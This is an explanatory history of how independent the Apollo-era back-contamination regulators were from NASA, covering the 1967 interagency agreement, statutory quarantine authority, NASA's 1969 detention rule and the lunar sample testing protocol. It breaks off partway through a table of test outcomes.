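# Independence of Contamination Regulators from the Mission Agencies They Oversee

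## Back contamination, the agencies involved and what independence means

Planetary protection is the set of rules and practices that limit the spread of living things between Earth and other worlds. Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth organisms to another world, for instance by a Mars lander with bacteria inside its electronics. Back contamination is the transfer of organisms from another world to Earth by returning crews, samples or spacecraft. The *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) gives the goal in both directions as control "to the degree possible". The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, draws up the common guidelines that spacefaring nations use.

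Forward contamination is mostly a problem for science. A probe that takes bacteria to Mars may ruin the search for Martian life, because later instruments could detect those bacteria and mistake them for Martian ones. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a NASA history of the subject, quotes a contractor who served on the staff of every NASA planetary protection officer as saying that the policy is "strictly to protect science". Back contamination, by contrast, puts at risk people, crops and wildlife that have no part in the mission and no say in it.

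NASA, the civilian space agency that the United States set up in October 1958, can be called a mission agency because its job is to carry out the risky activity. A contamination regulator is a person or body whose job is to limit contamination, and it may sit inside the mission agency or outside it. The two roles came into conflict over Apollo, after President Kennedy called in May 1961 for a Moon landing and safe return before the end of the decade.

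### Why worry about a dead Moon?

Most scientists in the 1960s thought the Moon was lifeless. Its surface has almost no air and no free water, swings between extremes of temperature, and is exposed to the Sun's full ultraviolet light. Elbert King, a geologist at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center (MSC) in Houston, which ran Apollo flights, argued that anyone designing a sterile surface would end up with the Moon's, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the landings.

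The subsurface was less certain. In *Biological Contamination of the Moon* (National Academies Press, 1961), the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a few tens of metres below the dust there might be large amounts of organic matter, some moisture, and steady temperatures close to ideal for Earth microbes. Sagan was mainly worried that Earth bacteria would multiply there, but the same conditions could also support native life, and he thought surviving lunar organisms much less implausible than people assumed. NASA had a reasonable reply, which Carter (2001) recounts in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*: the first crews would dig only four to six inches down, far above any buried life. But a Lockheed official who worked on spacecraft sterilisation pointed out that debris from space, possibly carrying living things, had always been hitting the Moon.

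A footnote in the National Academy of Sciences' *Policy Resolution Concerning Quarantine of Materials of Planetary Origin* (1960) gives arguments for and against the idea that extraterrestrial organisms, if they exist, could harm people. Germs that cause disease in humans usually need elaborate adaptations to spread between people and overcome the body's defences, and a microbe that evolved where there were no humans would have had no chance to acquire them. But human defences are adaptations too. They may work by recognising familiar proteins and carbohydrates, so an organism with a different chemistry might not provoke a response. An organism could also do serious economic damage without making anyone ill.

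Norman Horowitz, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, thought the worry was overblown. He said it rested on three assumptions: that microorganisms exist on other planets, that they are dangerous to humans, and that humans could not cope if they escaped from quarantine. A catastrophe requires all three to be true, so its probability is the product of the three probabilities. If each were one in a hundred (an illustration, not Horowitz's figure), the product would be one in a million. Horowitz said he would risk an early return trip if caution meant getting no Martian soil in his lifetime. He argued that Columbus's crews had brought syphilis home to Europe, but that Europeans would still have approved the voyages had they known about both the disease and the coming wealth. Aaron Novick, a biophysicist at the University of Oregon, responded angrily with the example of the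 myxoma virus, which at first killed 99 percent of Australia's rabbits. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who had gathered these scientists to discuss contamination, said modern methods made it possible to explore and still be careful.

They differ more in the size of the possible loss than in the odds. George Mueller, the head of NASA's manned space flight office, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million, and later that year he put it at one in a billion. Nobody had data on lunar organisms to support either number. If the first estimate were right and the worst outcome were the death of everyone then alive, roughly 3.4 billion people, the expected toll would be about 34 lives. That is a small expected loss for a Moon landing if you trust the estimate, but the calculation is of little use if you don't. Because nobody could check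 the odds, it mattered a good deal who decided what counted as safe enough.

### The warnings of 1960 and 1962

The first formal warning came before any American had flown in space, in a resolution of 29 February 1960 from the Space Science Board to NASA's Administrator. The board was the panel through which the National Academy of Sciences advised the government on space research. Most of the resolution is about institutions. The board wrote that NASA ran space exploration but "cannot be expected to take responsibility" for policy that was mainly about public health. The agencies that handled human and agricultural quarantine had the experience, but they had apparently taken no active interest in quarantine for other planets.

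The board asked NASA's Administrator to join the Surgeon General in creating an interagency committee. It was to include the Public Health Service, the departments of Agriculture and State, and the part of the Defense Department that dealt with biological warfare, and outside experts were to advise it. The National Academy of Sciences document also contains a diplomatic argument that the United States should take the lead and not appear to give way reluctantly to foreign opinion.

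NASA took little notice. It was busy with Project Mercury, its first attempt to put an American in space, and the danger seemed remote. The agency also had no influential advocate for the life sciences, and biologists had not pressed for its support the way physicists and astronomers had.

In 1962 a working group on biology at the board's summer study in Iowa tried again. According to Apollo Explorer, its members thought the hazard was small but advised NASA to be safe rather than sorry and quarantine returning astronauts, spacecraft and samples. "We can conceive of no more tragically ironic consequence" of the search for life, they wrote, than bringing destructive organisms home. Their advice also had little effect.

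In April 1963, Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine asked about the biological threat during budget hearings, and NASA officials promised studies and appropriate action. According to Meltzer, NASA did not follow through, because its managers thought harm was too unlikely to deserve more attention.

### The July 1964 conference

In June 1964 the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Moon Diseases Possible* that R. M. Lemmon, a chemist on a special biosciences panel, would recommend quarantining returning astronauts for at least three weeks. Engineers in Houston, meanwhile, were designing a facility to protect Moon rocks from Earth's contamination. As late as 7 July 1964 there was no plan for keeping lunar organisms inside the facility, according to National Academies Press' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*.

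Three weeks later, on 29 and 30 July, the Space Science Board convened officials from NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture and the Army's biological laboratories in Washington, along with academics in medicine, public health and zoology. They agreed that life on the Moon was very unlikely, but that nobody could rationally rule it out and that failing to find organisms would not prove there were none. An anonymous reader at MSC pencilled "Like witches" beside that last point. The criticism is fair, because no amount of testing could clear the Moon by that standard, and a regulator who applied it literally would never release anything.

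The conference did not apply it literally. Its advice was practical:

- Isolate astronauts, spacecraft and samples as soon as they return.
- Hold the astronauts for at least three weeks. Some participants wanted four or five.
- Examine the samples first behind "absolute biological barriers", and include tests for harm to Earth's plants and animals.
- Rehearse beforehand with harmless microbes, to find out where the equipment and methods leak.

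This time NASA accepted the recommendations and told the Houston engineers to redo their plans. But higher management moved slowly. NASA's Administrator and the Surgeon General did not discuss an interagency committee until May 1965, five years after the board had proposed one. The committee was formed in 1966 as the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC).

### Article IX

The United States submitted a draft space treaty to the United Nations in June 1966, and its wording on contamination survived into Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. One sentence of that article covers both forward and back contamination. It requires states to explore other worlds in a way that avoids "harmful contamination" of them and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from the introduction of extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt appropriate measures where necessary.

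Meltzer notes that the treaty never defines harmful contamination, so it is unclear whether the term means damage to a planet's ecology or only damage to research. In *Contamination of Earth's Ecosystem by Extraterrestrial Matter*, a law dissertation on the Apollo quarantine, Robinson (1970) took the word "harmful" as an admission that complete sterilisation is impossible. More important for independence, Article IX places the duty on states without specifying which part of a government should decide what measures are appropriate, or whether the agency flying the mission may decide that for itself.

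### Who was who

Four federal bodies were involved in the Apollo case. NASA's job was to fly missions and do research in space. The Public Health Service (PHS), under the Surgeon General, protected people's health and worked to keep infectious disease out of the country. Its Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta later became the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Department of Agriculture looked after crops and livestock, and the Department of the Interior looked after fish and wildlife. Apollo documents call Agriculture, Interior and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (the parent of the PHS) the "regulatory agencies". The National Academy of Sciences could advise all of these bodies but could not give them orders.

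The Lunar Receiving Laboratory (LRL) at MSC in Houston was where NASA quarantined Apollo crews and Moon samples and tested the samples for dangerous organisms. It also had to protect the rocks from Earth's air and microbes so that scientists could trust their measurements.

### The problem

NASA wanted to land on the Moon before 1970. It also knew far more than anyone else about how the spacecraft worked, how the crew would leave it and what could go wrong on the way, and it paid for the precautions. In October 1965 its estimate for the LRL building rose from $6.5 million to $9.1 million because of quarantine. Congress then allowed $8.1 million within NASA's budget, and the project staff had to shrink the building and give up a separate facility for quarantining the crew. Even when they act in good faith, people in that position will tend to find the argument for less quarantine persuasive.

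A meeting in Houston on 27 September 1965 shows what an outsider could change. King and MSC's medical staff had prepared the position that only subsurface samples should be treated as potentially hazardous, and that quarantine should end once tests found no exotic organisms. James Goddard, the head of the Communicable Disease Center, asked whether anyone could be certain that no microbe survived anywhere on the Moon, such as in sheltered spots. When nobody could, he insisted on strict quarantine, even at a cost of $50 million. MSC asked whether PHS immigration officers would admit Apollo crews handled like those of the earlier Gemini flights in Earth orbit, and was told they would not.

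King probably had the stronger argument about the lunar surface. Goddard won because he could keep the astronauts out of the country and was not responsible for achieving a landing by the end of the decade. His side also had a weakness, since it is easier to call $50 million worthwhile when most of it will come out of another agency's budget.

### The six parts of independence

This section splits independence into six parts and looks at each one, which is more useful than a single yes-or-no answer. A regulator can have its own statute but no staff, or excellent information but no power to act on it.

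- Legal power: does the regulator have authority of its own, or only what the mission agency lends it? The PHS had a statute for keeping out communicable disease, whereas Robinson argued that NASA had no clear authority to quarantine anyone.
- Membership and votes: who sits on the deciding body, and how do their votes count? In 1967 the regulatory agencies agreed to take no action affecting the lunar programme without a unanimous recommendation from the ICBC's member agencies, and NASA was a member.
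- Money and staff: who pays for the work and employs the people who do it? The money for the LRL came through NASA.
- Access to information: can the regulator see the work for itself? Briggs Phillips, the ICBC's on-site representative for the laboratory, reported in December 1966 that it had no director and very little staff.
- Power to stop: can the regulator delay or forbid a launch, landing or release, as opposed to advising against it? In theory, Carter writes, the PHS could have held up the whole landing programme by refusing to certify NASA's containment procedures.
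- Security of office: can the mission agency remove the person whose approval it needs? In June 1969 a senior MSC manager temporarily took over from the LRL's director for a rehearsal that technical staff found as unsatisfactory as the one in March, then called it a success and certified the laboratory as ready.

The last example shows how easily a mission agency can replace the person who signs, but NASA was not removing a determined defender of quarantine. The displaced director, Persa Raymond Bell, was himself a NASA manager and thought quarantine a waste of time and money.

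The six parts also apply to the later arrangement, in which the contamination regulator is a Planetary Protection Officer employed by NASA. Under a NASA policy directive, this officer certifies missions to NASA's leadership.

### What independence is not

Independence is different from competence. Walter Kemmerer, who ran the quarantine programme at the LRL, worked for NASA but knew the laboratory and its biology about as well as anyone. Outside biologists had more freedom to object, but Carter reports that the few people who really believed in moon germs could not agree on how to look for them. An independent regulator can still be wrong, or not know how to proceed, when nobody has seen the hazard.

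Independence is also different from strictness. In 1969 Edward Anders, a University of Chicago chemist who did not work for NASA, and several colleagues offered to expose themselves to the Moon rocks and even to swallow small samples, as Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* reported. These outsiders wanted fewer precautions than NASA did. Some of the firmest language came from inside the agency. After the September 1965 meeting, Owen Maynard, an engineering division chief at MSC, told staff to assume that they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth".

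Strict wording offers little assurance, however, if outsiders can't check what supports it. In the same Time article, a critic named Alexander said people in the Apollo programme had told him things like "Of course, it's a sham, but what else could we do?" This is hearsay from unnamed insiders and can't settle whether the quarantine was sound. Alexander proposed that NASA publish its quarantine plans in full and ask other scientists to criticise them.

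## Who gave the Apollo committee its power, and who sat on it

In September 1965 the PHS told NASA that it would turn away Apollo astronauts if NASA handled them like the Gemini crews, but nobody had established that the law let it do so. In April of that year, as Meltzer recounts, Lawrence Hall, whom the PHS had assigned to NASA to work on planetary quarantine, asked a NASA lawyer what authority each agency had over material from another world. An agency with that authority could refuse entry to the rocks, the spacecraft and possibly the astronauts. By 17 August NASA and the PHS had agreed that the PHS was responsible for any threat to the nation's health from extraterrestrial life, and that the Department of Agriculture had a similar responsibility for crops and farm animals. They thought the Department of the Interior might have an interest but would not press for a role.

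### From the Houston meeting to the committee

The health and agriculture officials at the Houston meeting wanted at least 30 days of quarantine for all samples and 21 to 30 days for astronauts. They also wanted the laboratory's protective systems designed as if for a highly dangerous germ from Earth. Hall thought the meeting had at least shown MSC what the regulators wanted, but that the regulators still did not understand why MSC resisted. On 13 October George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, told MSC to draw up a budget that included isolating the crews.

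On 15 November Hugh Dryden, NASA's Deputy Administrator, wrote to the Surgeon General, William Stewart, that the PHS "should assume a leadership role" in anticipating problems that human space flight might bring to Earth. Dryden proposed a PHS liaison officer at NASA and an interdepartmental advisory committee, which he hoped a senior PHS scientist would chair. He also asked for help justifying the cost to the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed agencies' spending requests.

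Stewart replied on 22 December to James Webb, NASA's Administrator. He accepted the liaison officer, offered help with the budget, and agreed to a committee that would "guide NASA" in avoiding contamination of the Earth. He suggested James Goddard, who had done the arguing at Houston, as its chairman. In the passages Meltzer quotes, neither man proposed giving the committee the power to refuse anything.

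NASA began setting up the ICBC in January 1966. Goddard left to run the Food and Drug Administration, so on 4 February Stewart gave the chair to David Sencer, the new chief of the Communicable Disease Center. That same month Sencer's assistant chief, John Bagby, sent Congress a written case for building containment into the LRL. This gave NASA the budget help that Dryden had asked for. The money was for quarantine, so Bagby's support doesn't mean that NASA had captured him, but the PHS had now endorsed a NASA building in Houston, under NASA's management.

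### What the 1967 agreement bound NASA to do

The committee had been meeting for more than a year before its members' agencies signed formal terms. On 24 August 1967 NASA, the three regulatory agencies and the National Academy of Sciences did so, in an agreement that Robinson reprints in full. Its main clause lists four things that NASA could not do without first consulting the head, or a designated representative, of each of the other parties:

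- adopt or change procedures for isolating astronauts or lunar material, where these bore on back contamination;
- adopt or change the LRL's plans, or the standards for testing its containment;
- adopt or change the procedures for quarantine tests, or depart from them;
- release astronauts or lunar material from quarantine.

NASA could skip the consultation if the committee members from the regulatory agencies and the Academy had unanimously recommended the step.

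If the Agriculture member objected to releasing the rocks, there would be no unanimous recommendation, and NASA would have to consult. The "designated representative" it consulted could be the same member who had just objected, because each agency had to put at least one such representative on the committee. Under the agreement, NASA could then release the rocks without obtaining consent, waiting for a set period, answering the objection in writing or taking the dispute to the White House.

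A member who disagreed had no veto but would send a separate report to NASA's Administrator, with copies to the heads of the other departments and the Academy. A cabinet secretary would then have a written warning on file from a named expert, and an Administrator who ignored it would bear the blame if anything went wrong.

The regulatory agencies took on a matching duty to consult the other parties before starting any action that might affect a lunar mission, unless all the agencies on the committee, including NASA, had recommended it. Contrary to a looser summary, the text does not require unanimity before they could act. The PHS kept whatever power it had to bar a crew, provided it consulted NASA first.

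In an emergency, either side could act without consulting the other. If something unexpected happened, any NASA official responsible for any aspect of the mission could depart from the agreed procedures on his own judgement, then notify the other agencies by telephone or telegram and send a report. Some such exception was unavoidable, since a recovery crew could not wait for a committee while a capsule sank. But because NASA ran the missions, someone from NASA would usually have decided what counted as an emergency.

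Several smaller terms also favoured NASA:

- Other agencies needed NASA's approval to publish information about lunar astronauts, lunar material or back contamination, although individual members could answer questions within their own expertise.
- The parties expected no money to change hands, so the committee had no budget.
- Any party could leave on 60 days' notice.
- The committee would expire on 1 March 1968 unless NASA's Administrator stated in writing, within the preceding 60 days, that keeping it was in the public interest.

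The committee was still at work in 1970, so an Administrator evidently renewed it. But from then on, it existed only because the head of NASA, the agency it was supposed to restrain, chose to keep it.

### Counting the members

The agreement gave NASA six of the committee's eleven seats, the PHS two, and Agriculture, Interior and the Academy one each. Published counts nevertheless differ because of two choices.

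All the lists agree on the original eleven members. They included Sencer and Bagby of the PHS, Ernest Saulmon of Agriculture, John Buckley of Interior and Wolf Vishniac, a University of Rochester biologist who represented the Academy. Five clearly worked for NASA: Charles Berry and Aleck Bond at MSC, Harold Klein at the Ames Research Center in California, and John Pickering and Leonard Reiffel at headquarters. The eleventh, Briggs Phillips, was a PHS employee whom the agency had posted to MSC as its representative. Meltzer lists him under NASA, as a liaison in the LRL's programme office, while Apollo Explorer's history lists him under the PHS.

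The other choice is whether to count alternates, who attended when a regular member could not. Meltzer names six of them, three from NASA.

| Count | How it treats Phillips | Alternates | NASA members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's text of the agreement | Counts seats, not people | Left out | 6 of 11 |
| Meltzer, regular members only | NASA | Left out | 6 of 11 |
| Apollo Explorer | PHS | Left out | 5 of 11 |
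| Meltzer, every name | NASA | Included | 9 of 17 |

For measuring independence, Phillips should be counted with the PHS, which employed him and had sent him to look after its interests. NASA then had five of the eleven original members, although the agreement reserved six seats for it. Apollo Explorer adds that Hall joined later in 1967 from NASA's space science office. Hall had also come from the PHS, so a count of the later committee must also settle whether to place him with NASA or the PHS.

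The committee had no voting rule, so the number of members matters less than it seems to. *Restricted by Whom* (Pugel 2017), a NASA slide history of these arrangements, refers to "voting members", but the agreement provides for none. When all the members agreed, the chairman sent a single report to NASA's Administrator; otherwise, members reported individually or jointly. "We don't vote," Pickering told reporters in June 1969, explaining that members who disagreed could write a minority report.

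Robinson found this hard to take seriously, because a report could not be a minority report if nobody had defined the majority. Robinson also objected that without a vote, members might not learn how strongly their colleagues felt, and that most decisions came so close to a deadline that a dissenter had little time to persuade anyone. These complaints are fair, but a simple vote could have been worse for the outsiders, because six NASA members voting together would have won every time. Under the consultation clause, NASA's own members did not count towards unanimity, so one outsider could at least force a discussion.

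Control of the meetings mattered more. The PHS held both the chair and the deputy chair. Either the chairman or NASA could call a meeting, and NASA approved the agenda. NASA's Administrator chose the executive secretary from among the NASA members, and the committee could not meet unless the secretary or another salaried NASA employee was present. These terms read like standard wording for government advisory committees and may not have been aimed at the outside members, but they did prevent the outsiders from formally meeting by themselves.

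### Did the agencies' own laws reach the Moon?

In 1970 Robinson examined the statutes of the committee's member agencies and concluded that they could not make up for what the committee itself lacked. He was a critic with good access. His acknowledgements thank Hall and Robert Wojtal, a NASA lawyer who had been instrumental in drafting the agency's quarantine regulations.

The PHS had the best claim. The Public Health Service Act allowed regulations to keep communicable diseases out of the United States, including regulations for detaining people. Robinson saw three obstacles:

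- Officials could detain people only on account of diseases that the president had listed in an executive order, and nobody could list a disease that nobody had seen.
- The power over arrivals covered people coming from a foreign country or an American possession. No one had yet read "foreign country" to include the Moon.
- A further provision covered anyone whom officials reasonably believed to have a communicable disease at an infectious stage. State courts in Illinois, California and Iowa had held that mere suspicion was not enough to justify quarantine, and a healthy astronaut would hardly have raised even that.

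The Agriculture Department's plant laws let it quarantine any article that could carry a dangerous plant disease or insect. Robinson read them as requiring a reason to believe that the article was infested, but in Apollo's case the most anyone could say was that it might be. The department's animal-disease laws covered articles and animals but not people, so it might have been able to quarantine the rocks, but it could not have quarantined the crew.

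Interior had the weakest legal claim. Pugel points to the Fish and Wildlife Act of 1956, which told the Secretary to investigate matters affecting fish and wildlife, and asks whether an ocean landing could have affected commercial fishing. That duty to investigate did not allow Interior to hold a ship or a crew. Its influence came through technical advice on which animal species to use in the laboratory tests and on the use of the astronauts' isolation garments in water.

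The health and agriculture statutes assumed a disease that someone could name, and a lunar one had no name.

No court ever tested Robinson's reading. He accepted that Congress could have passed a suitable law, since the Supreme Court had consistently upheld state quarantines, although those dealt with known diseases. A judge asked to free an astronaut in July 1969 might well have found a reason to keep him in quarantine. So Goddard's threat in 1965 may have worked even though it had no legal force. Apollo Explorer's account suggests that it worked because the scientists had made back contamination a public question, and a political fight over it could have brought Apollo a great deal of bad publicity. NASA did not want a public test of whether the PHS could keep its astronauts out.

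### The president's memorandum

All of these agencies were subject to one higher check, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235*, which President Kennedy approved on 17 April 1963. It covered large experiments that "might have significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment". It applied even when an agency felt sure that any allegation of such effects would prove unfounded, much as NASA did about lunar germs.

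The agency head had to notify the president's science adviser early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment, and had to supply an evaluation of the experiment's importance and possible effects. The adviser could ask for more studies or commission an independent one, and then made a recommendation to the president. Any experiment that might have significant or prolonged adverse effects needed the president's approval. Pugel lists the Apollo launches among the occasions when NASA used the memorandum. A 1977 directive, PD/NSC-25, succeeded it.

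Formally, this was a stronger power to stop than anything in the 1967 agreement. But the president held it, and both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had committed themselves to a landing in the 1960s. Consulting the National Academy of Sciences was optional. The health and agriculture secretaries received copies of the memorandum, but it gave them no say in the decision. The memorandum was also marked confidential, so a worried scientist outside government could hardly have invoked it.

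### NASA's own quarantine rule

On 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 lifted off, NASA published a regulation in the Federal Register that gave the agency power to detain people. The regulation, 14 CFR Part 1211, which Robinson also reprints, applied to anyone or anything "extraterrestrially exposed". Read literally, the definition covered an unlimited chain of contacts, so if A touched the Moon, B touched A and C touched B, all three were exposed.

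NASA could apprehend and quarantine anyone it had probable cause to believe was exposed, "with or without the benefit of a hearing". Armed guards would secure the perimeter of the station, and anyone who entered the station during a quarantine consented to being held if exposed. Detainees would get a reasonable opportunity to telephone a lawyer as soon as practicable. If a court ordered a detainee's release, NASA staff were not to comply without the approval of NASA's General Counsel and Administrator. Breaking the rules could bring a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison or both.

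The Administrator delegated the power to start and end a quarantine to two subordinates, each for the missions in their charge. For Apollo, this was the associate administrator for manned space flight, who was responsible for getting the crews to the Moon and back. The consultation clause of the 1967 agreement still applied to releases, but the official who would sign the order had the most to lose from a long quarantine.

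Under the regulation, if the health or agriculture department used its own quarantine authority over a person or an object, NASA would not use its own and would lend that department the Lunar Receiving Laboratory. The exception was NASA's astronauts, other NASA personnel and mission property, which NASA would quarantine itself whatever the other departments did.

Robinson doubted every authority that the regulation cited:

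- The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 let NASA make rules about its own operations. Robinson thought that too general to support locking up private citizens, because Congress had always set detailed limits when it granted quarantine powers.
- The Act's security section dealt with loyalty checks, secrets and espionage.
- The criminal statute punished breaches of valid regulations and could not make this one valid.
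- Robinson read Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty as requiring Congress to legislate before officials could use it against individuals.
- NASA also cited its own management instructions, one of which was the 1967 agreement restated as NASA policy. In effect, NASA was citing itself.

NASA's position had some support. Congress had paid for a quarantine laboratory in 1966 after hearing its purpose, which Robinson called tentative support for a power to quarantine. He added that Congress had apparently not known the scope of the regulation until the day it took effect. Under its terms of reference, the committee was to consider whether any agency needed new statutory authority, so somebody had seen the gap in authority by 1967. Robinson explained that the rule came late because officials concluded, apparently just before launch, that the other departments lacked the authority they needed.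 NASA then acted alone, without asking Congress for a law.

NASA also had LRL staff sign forms agreeing to quarantine and giving up any right to sue individuals for wrongful confinement. Robinson saw this as a sign that officials doubted their own powers, since a sound quarantine law would not need a contract. For the people who signed, the forms probably mattered more than the regulation. Astronauts and laboratory workers were volunteers who expected to be confined. The legal weakness would have become clear if an outsider, such as a sailor or a reporter, had touched something contaminated and refused to stay.

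### Could a citizen have gone to court?

Robinson raised another way to stop a mission, a lawsuit by a private citizen. The plaintiff would first have needed standing, meaning a personal legal stake. Courts had dismissed suits that Linus Pauling and others brought against nuclear testing, ruling that possible harm from a worldwide rise in radiation did not give them standing. Robinson thought judges were becoming more willing to grant it and cited a 1970 decision from Colorado that let people challenge the Atomic Energy Commission over radioactive particles.

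The plaintiff would also have had to show a threat of irreparable harm without any organism as evidence. Robinson argued that a court should consider the size of the possible damage and the adequacy of the precautions, without demanding proof that harm would occur. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to imagine a judge halting Apollo 11 because of it. Timing made a challenge even harder. Agencies normally had to give 30 days' notice before a rule took effect, but NASA waived this requirement as impracticable and contrary to the public interest, even though the government had been discussing lunar quarantine for years.

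### Policy-making board or shield?

Historians disagree about how much power the committee had. Apollo Explorer calls it the "policy-making board" on quarantine and says that, in theory, all the regulatory agencies concerned had to approve before NASA could release samples. On this reading, the committee could impose requirements that NASA had to meet.

Michaelsen and Mahoney (1976) came to nearly the opposite view in *Organizational Strategies for Protection Against Back Contamination*, a University of Minnesota study for NASA. They wrote it when NASA was considering bringing samples back from Mars, and they also compared other ways of dividing the responsibility. They concluded that NASA had created the committee as a way of "fending off pressures from the concerned agencies" and of keeping those agencies from doing anything that might frustrate Apollo's main mission. Their evidence was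 mostly about how the committee was set up. Its listed functions were to advise, recommend, consider and review. NASA held six seats and all the money, and the outside members had other full-time jobs and little time for the committee. Phillips had no authority over anyone at MSC and could only persuade people there or report back to the PHS.

They also drew on organisation theory to argue that a committee of experts works well when its members share a goal but are unsure how to reach it. Here the members' goals differed, because keeping germs out was part of the PHS's central purpose, while for NASA it was a constraint on a Moon landing. Treating that conflict as a technical question let NASA avoid bargaining over it openly.

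Michaelsen and Mahoney are right about the text of the agreement, which required NASA to consult but not to obey. They are less convincing about NASA's motive. The idea of an interagency committee came from outside NASA, years before Dryden wrote his letter. NASA accepted it under pressure and then negotiated terms that suited it. Most agencies would have done the same, so the terms need not reflect a plan to neutralise the PHS.

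Apollo Explorer's reading fits NASA's behaviour in 1966 and 1967, when it enlarged its laboratory plans, bought a mobile quarantine trailer and sent its test procedures to the committee for review. But the agreement does not explain that behaviour, most of which came before the signing. NASA complied because the agencies behind the committee could object in public and, for all anyone knew, close the border. That kind of power is strongest while a mission is being planned. It weakens as the launch approaches, when the cost of delay rises and the regulator, too, finds it harder to refuse publicly, as the dispute over opening the capsule at sea later showed.

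## How the committee certified the laboratory, released samples and ended quarantine

In January 1967, seven months before the agencies signed their agreement, MSC tried to shorten the approval process for release from quarantine. Otherwise, the regulatory agencies' approvals would have had to pass through NASA headquarters before reaching Houston. Robert Gilruth, MSC's director, sent his deputy, George Low, to Atlanta to discuss this with David Sencer, the committee's chairman.

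### One signature in Houston

Low and Sencer readily agreed on a shorter process, according to Apollo Explorer. The committee would write the quarantine procedures, and its representative in Houston would certify to Gilruth that the laboratory had followed them. Gilruth would then end the quarantine. Headquarters had already indicated that it could delegate NASA's release authority to him.

The arrangement would get rocks to university scientists faster, because they would not have to wait for several agencies to sign. *Lunar Receiving Laboratory Project History* (Mangus and Larsen, 2004) recounts that MSC staff also wanted the committee to stick to broad policy and leave the details to experts at the centre. MSC proposed that Briggs Phillips, the PHS officer already posted there, make day-to-day decisions, and the committee agreed.

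This arrangement would have weakened the separation between the regulators and NASA. Phillips would have certified only that the laboratory had followed the protocol, not that the results were reassuring. An Agriculture Department scientist worried by an odd plant test would have had no part in the last step. Phillips also worked every day among people whose schedule depended on his signature, and in December 1966 he had complained that his role needed a more precise definition. Still, he was a PHS employee, so Gilruth could not have released anything on the word of his own staff alone. In November 1966 Sencer had suggested that NASA make Phillips director of the laboratory, which would have weakened the separation further because Phillips would have been certifying his own work.

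Sencer got two concessions in return. At a meeting in Atlanta on 16 January, which Low attended, NASA agreed that quarantine was the laboratory's first priority and that the chief of the laboratory's biomedical branch could impose quarantine requirements on every part of the operation, including the geologists' work.

The single-signature arrangement does not seem to have lasted until the landings. Mangus and Larsen write that by 1969 officials in Houston had no control over when quarantine ended. They had to wait for the Office of Manned Space Flight at headquarters, which waited for the regulatory agencies. This fits the July 1969 regulation, which gave the head of that office the power to end an Apollo quarantine. The longer process was still quick for Apollo 11. The committee reviewed the early results on 10 August 1969, and the crew left quarantine that evening.

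### What the tests were looking for

Early in 1966 MSC hired Baylor College of Medicine in Houston to design the biological tests, known as the protocol. The aim was to clear samples within 30 days of arrival unless signs of lunar life appeared. Technicians would look for organisms under a microscope and then expose a range of plants and animals to lunar material.

The committee reviewed Baylor's plan in December 1966. Wolf Vishniac, the member from the National Academy of Sciences, saw that the plan's many tests would need a lot of material. In a letter of February 1967, he asked what the laboratory would do if the crew came home with only a few grams or, in the extreme case, only the dust they had inhaled in the cabin. Testing might then use up everything and leave other scientists nothing to study.

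He proposed that the tests search only for infectious organisms that were a clear danger to the Earth, rather than for life in general. If organisms existed on other worlds, he argued, continued exploration was bound to bring them to Earth eventually, whatever the precautions. Some project managers at MSC, who thought the quarantine rules were becoming unworkable, privately welcomed the proposal.

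Vishniac's premise that contamination is inevitable in the long run is a weak reason to narrow the search, because a delay still gives people time to study an organism and prepare for it. A better argument is that a harmless organism does not justify holding the samples. But a search for infections alone might miss an organism that did only economic damage, a possibility the Academy had raised in 1960.

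In March 1967 the committee moved part of the way towards him. It decided to use a few well-understood living systems, chosen for their sensitivity, so that the tests would need less material and give quicker results. In June it calculated that an acceptable protocol would take 1.2 kilograms of material. A scientific conference at Santa Cruz had recommended using no more than 5 percent of the returned material for quarantine tests. Under that limit, the protocol required a return of 24 kilograms, roughly the load that NASA expected a crew to bring back. A return of 10 kilograms would have left only 0.5 kilograms for testing, so the committee kept working on a smaller set of tests for a crew that returned with less.

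The rules NASA finally followed were broader than Vishniac's. *Biomedical Results of Apollo* (Johnston, Dietlein and Berry, 1975), NASA's own account of its medical work, lists the guidelines. Everyone was to assume that dangerous, replicating microbes existed on the Moon. The tests would look for anything that caused disease in some Earth species or could establish itself here and alter the ecology. They would not look for poisons, because poisons do not multiply. NASA also limited the tests to species of known ecological importance and to the facilities Congress had approved, so the building's budget partly determined how thorough the tests could be.

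The plan to use only a few species did not last either. Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues write in *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials* that the aim was to use as many different kinds of organisms as possible. Staff exposed 35 plant species to material from Apollo 11 and 12, and 15 animal species to material from the first four landings. They tried to grow microbes from the samples at four temperatures between 4 and 55 °C, in air, air with added carbon dioxide, and nitrogen. They injected lunar material into mice, put it into the windpipes of guinea pigs and mixed it into the food of cockroaches and flies. For Apollo 14 they drilled holes in oyster shells to get the material inside. To look for viruses, they treated mammal, bird and fish cells with liquid from lunar suspensions.

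The tests used about 500 grams for each investigation. For Apollo 11, which returned about 22 kilograms, that was well below the 5 percent limit of about 1.1 kilograms.

Staff found no lunar organism, but a few results needed explaining. Many oysters died during the Apollo 11 and 14 tests. The deaths occurred in every group, and staff could find no link with lunar material. Extracts from culture media that had touched a mixture from the two Apollo 11 core tubes killed every microbe species tested. Nobody could explain the effect or reproduce it with other core samples. Several plants grew better in lunar soil than without it.

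### Three results and what followed

By the end of the summer of 1967, the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination had decided what would happen after the tests. Its *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions* sorts the possible findings into three categories.

| First result | Question to settle | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No living organism and no harm to test species | Are the data valid and reliable? | The committee recommends release and the regulatory agencies give formal clearance |
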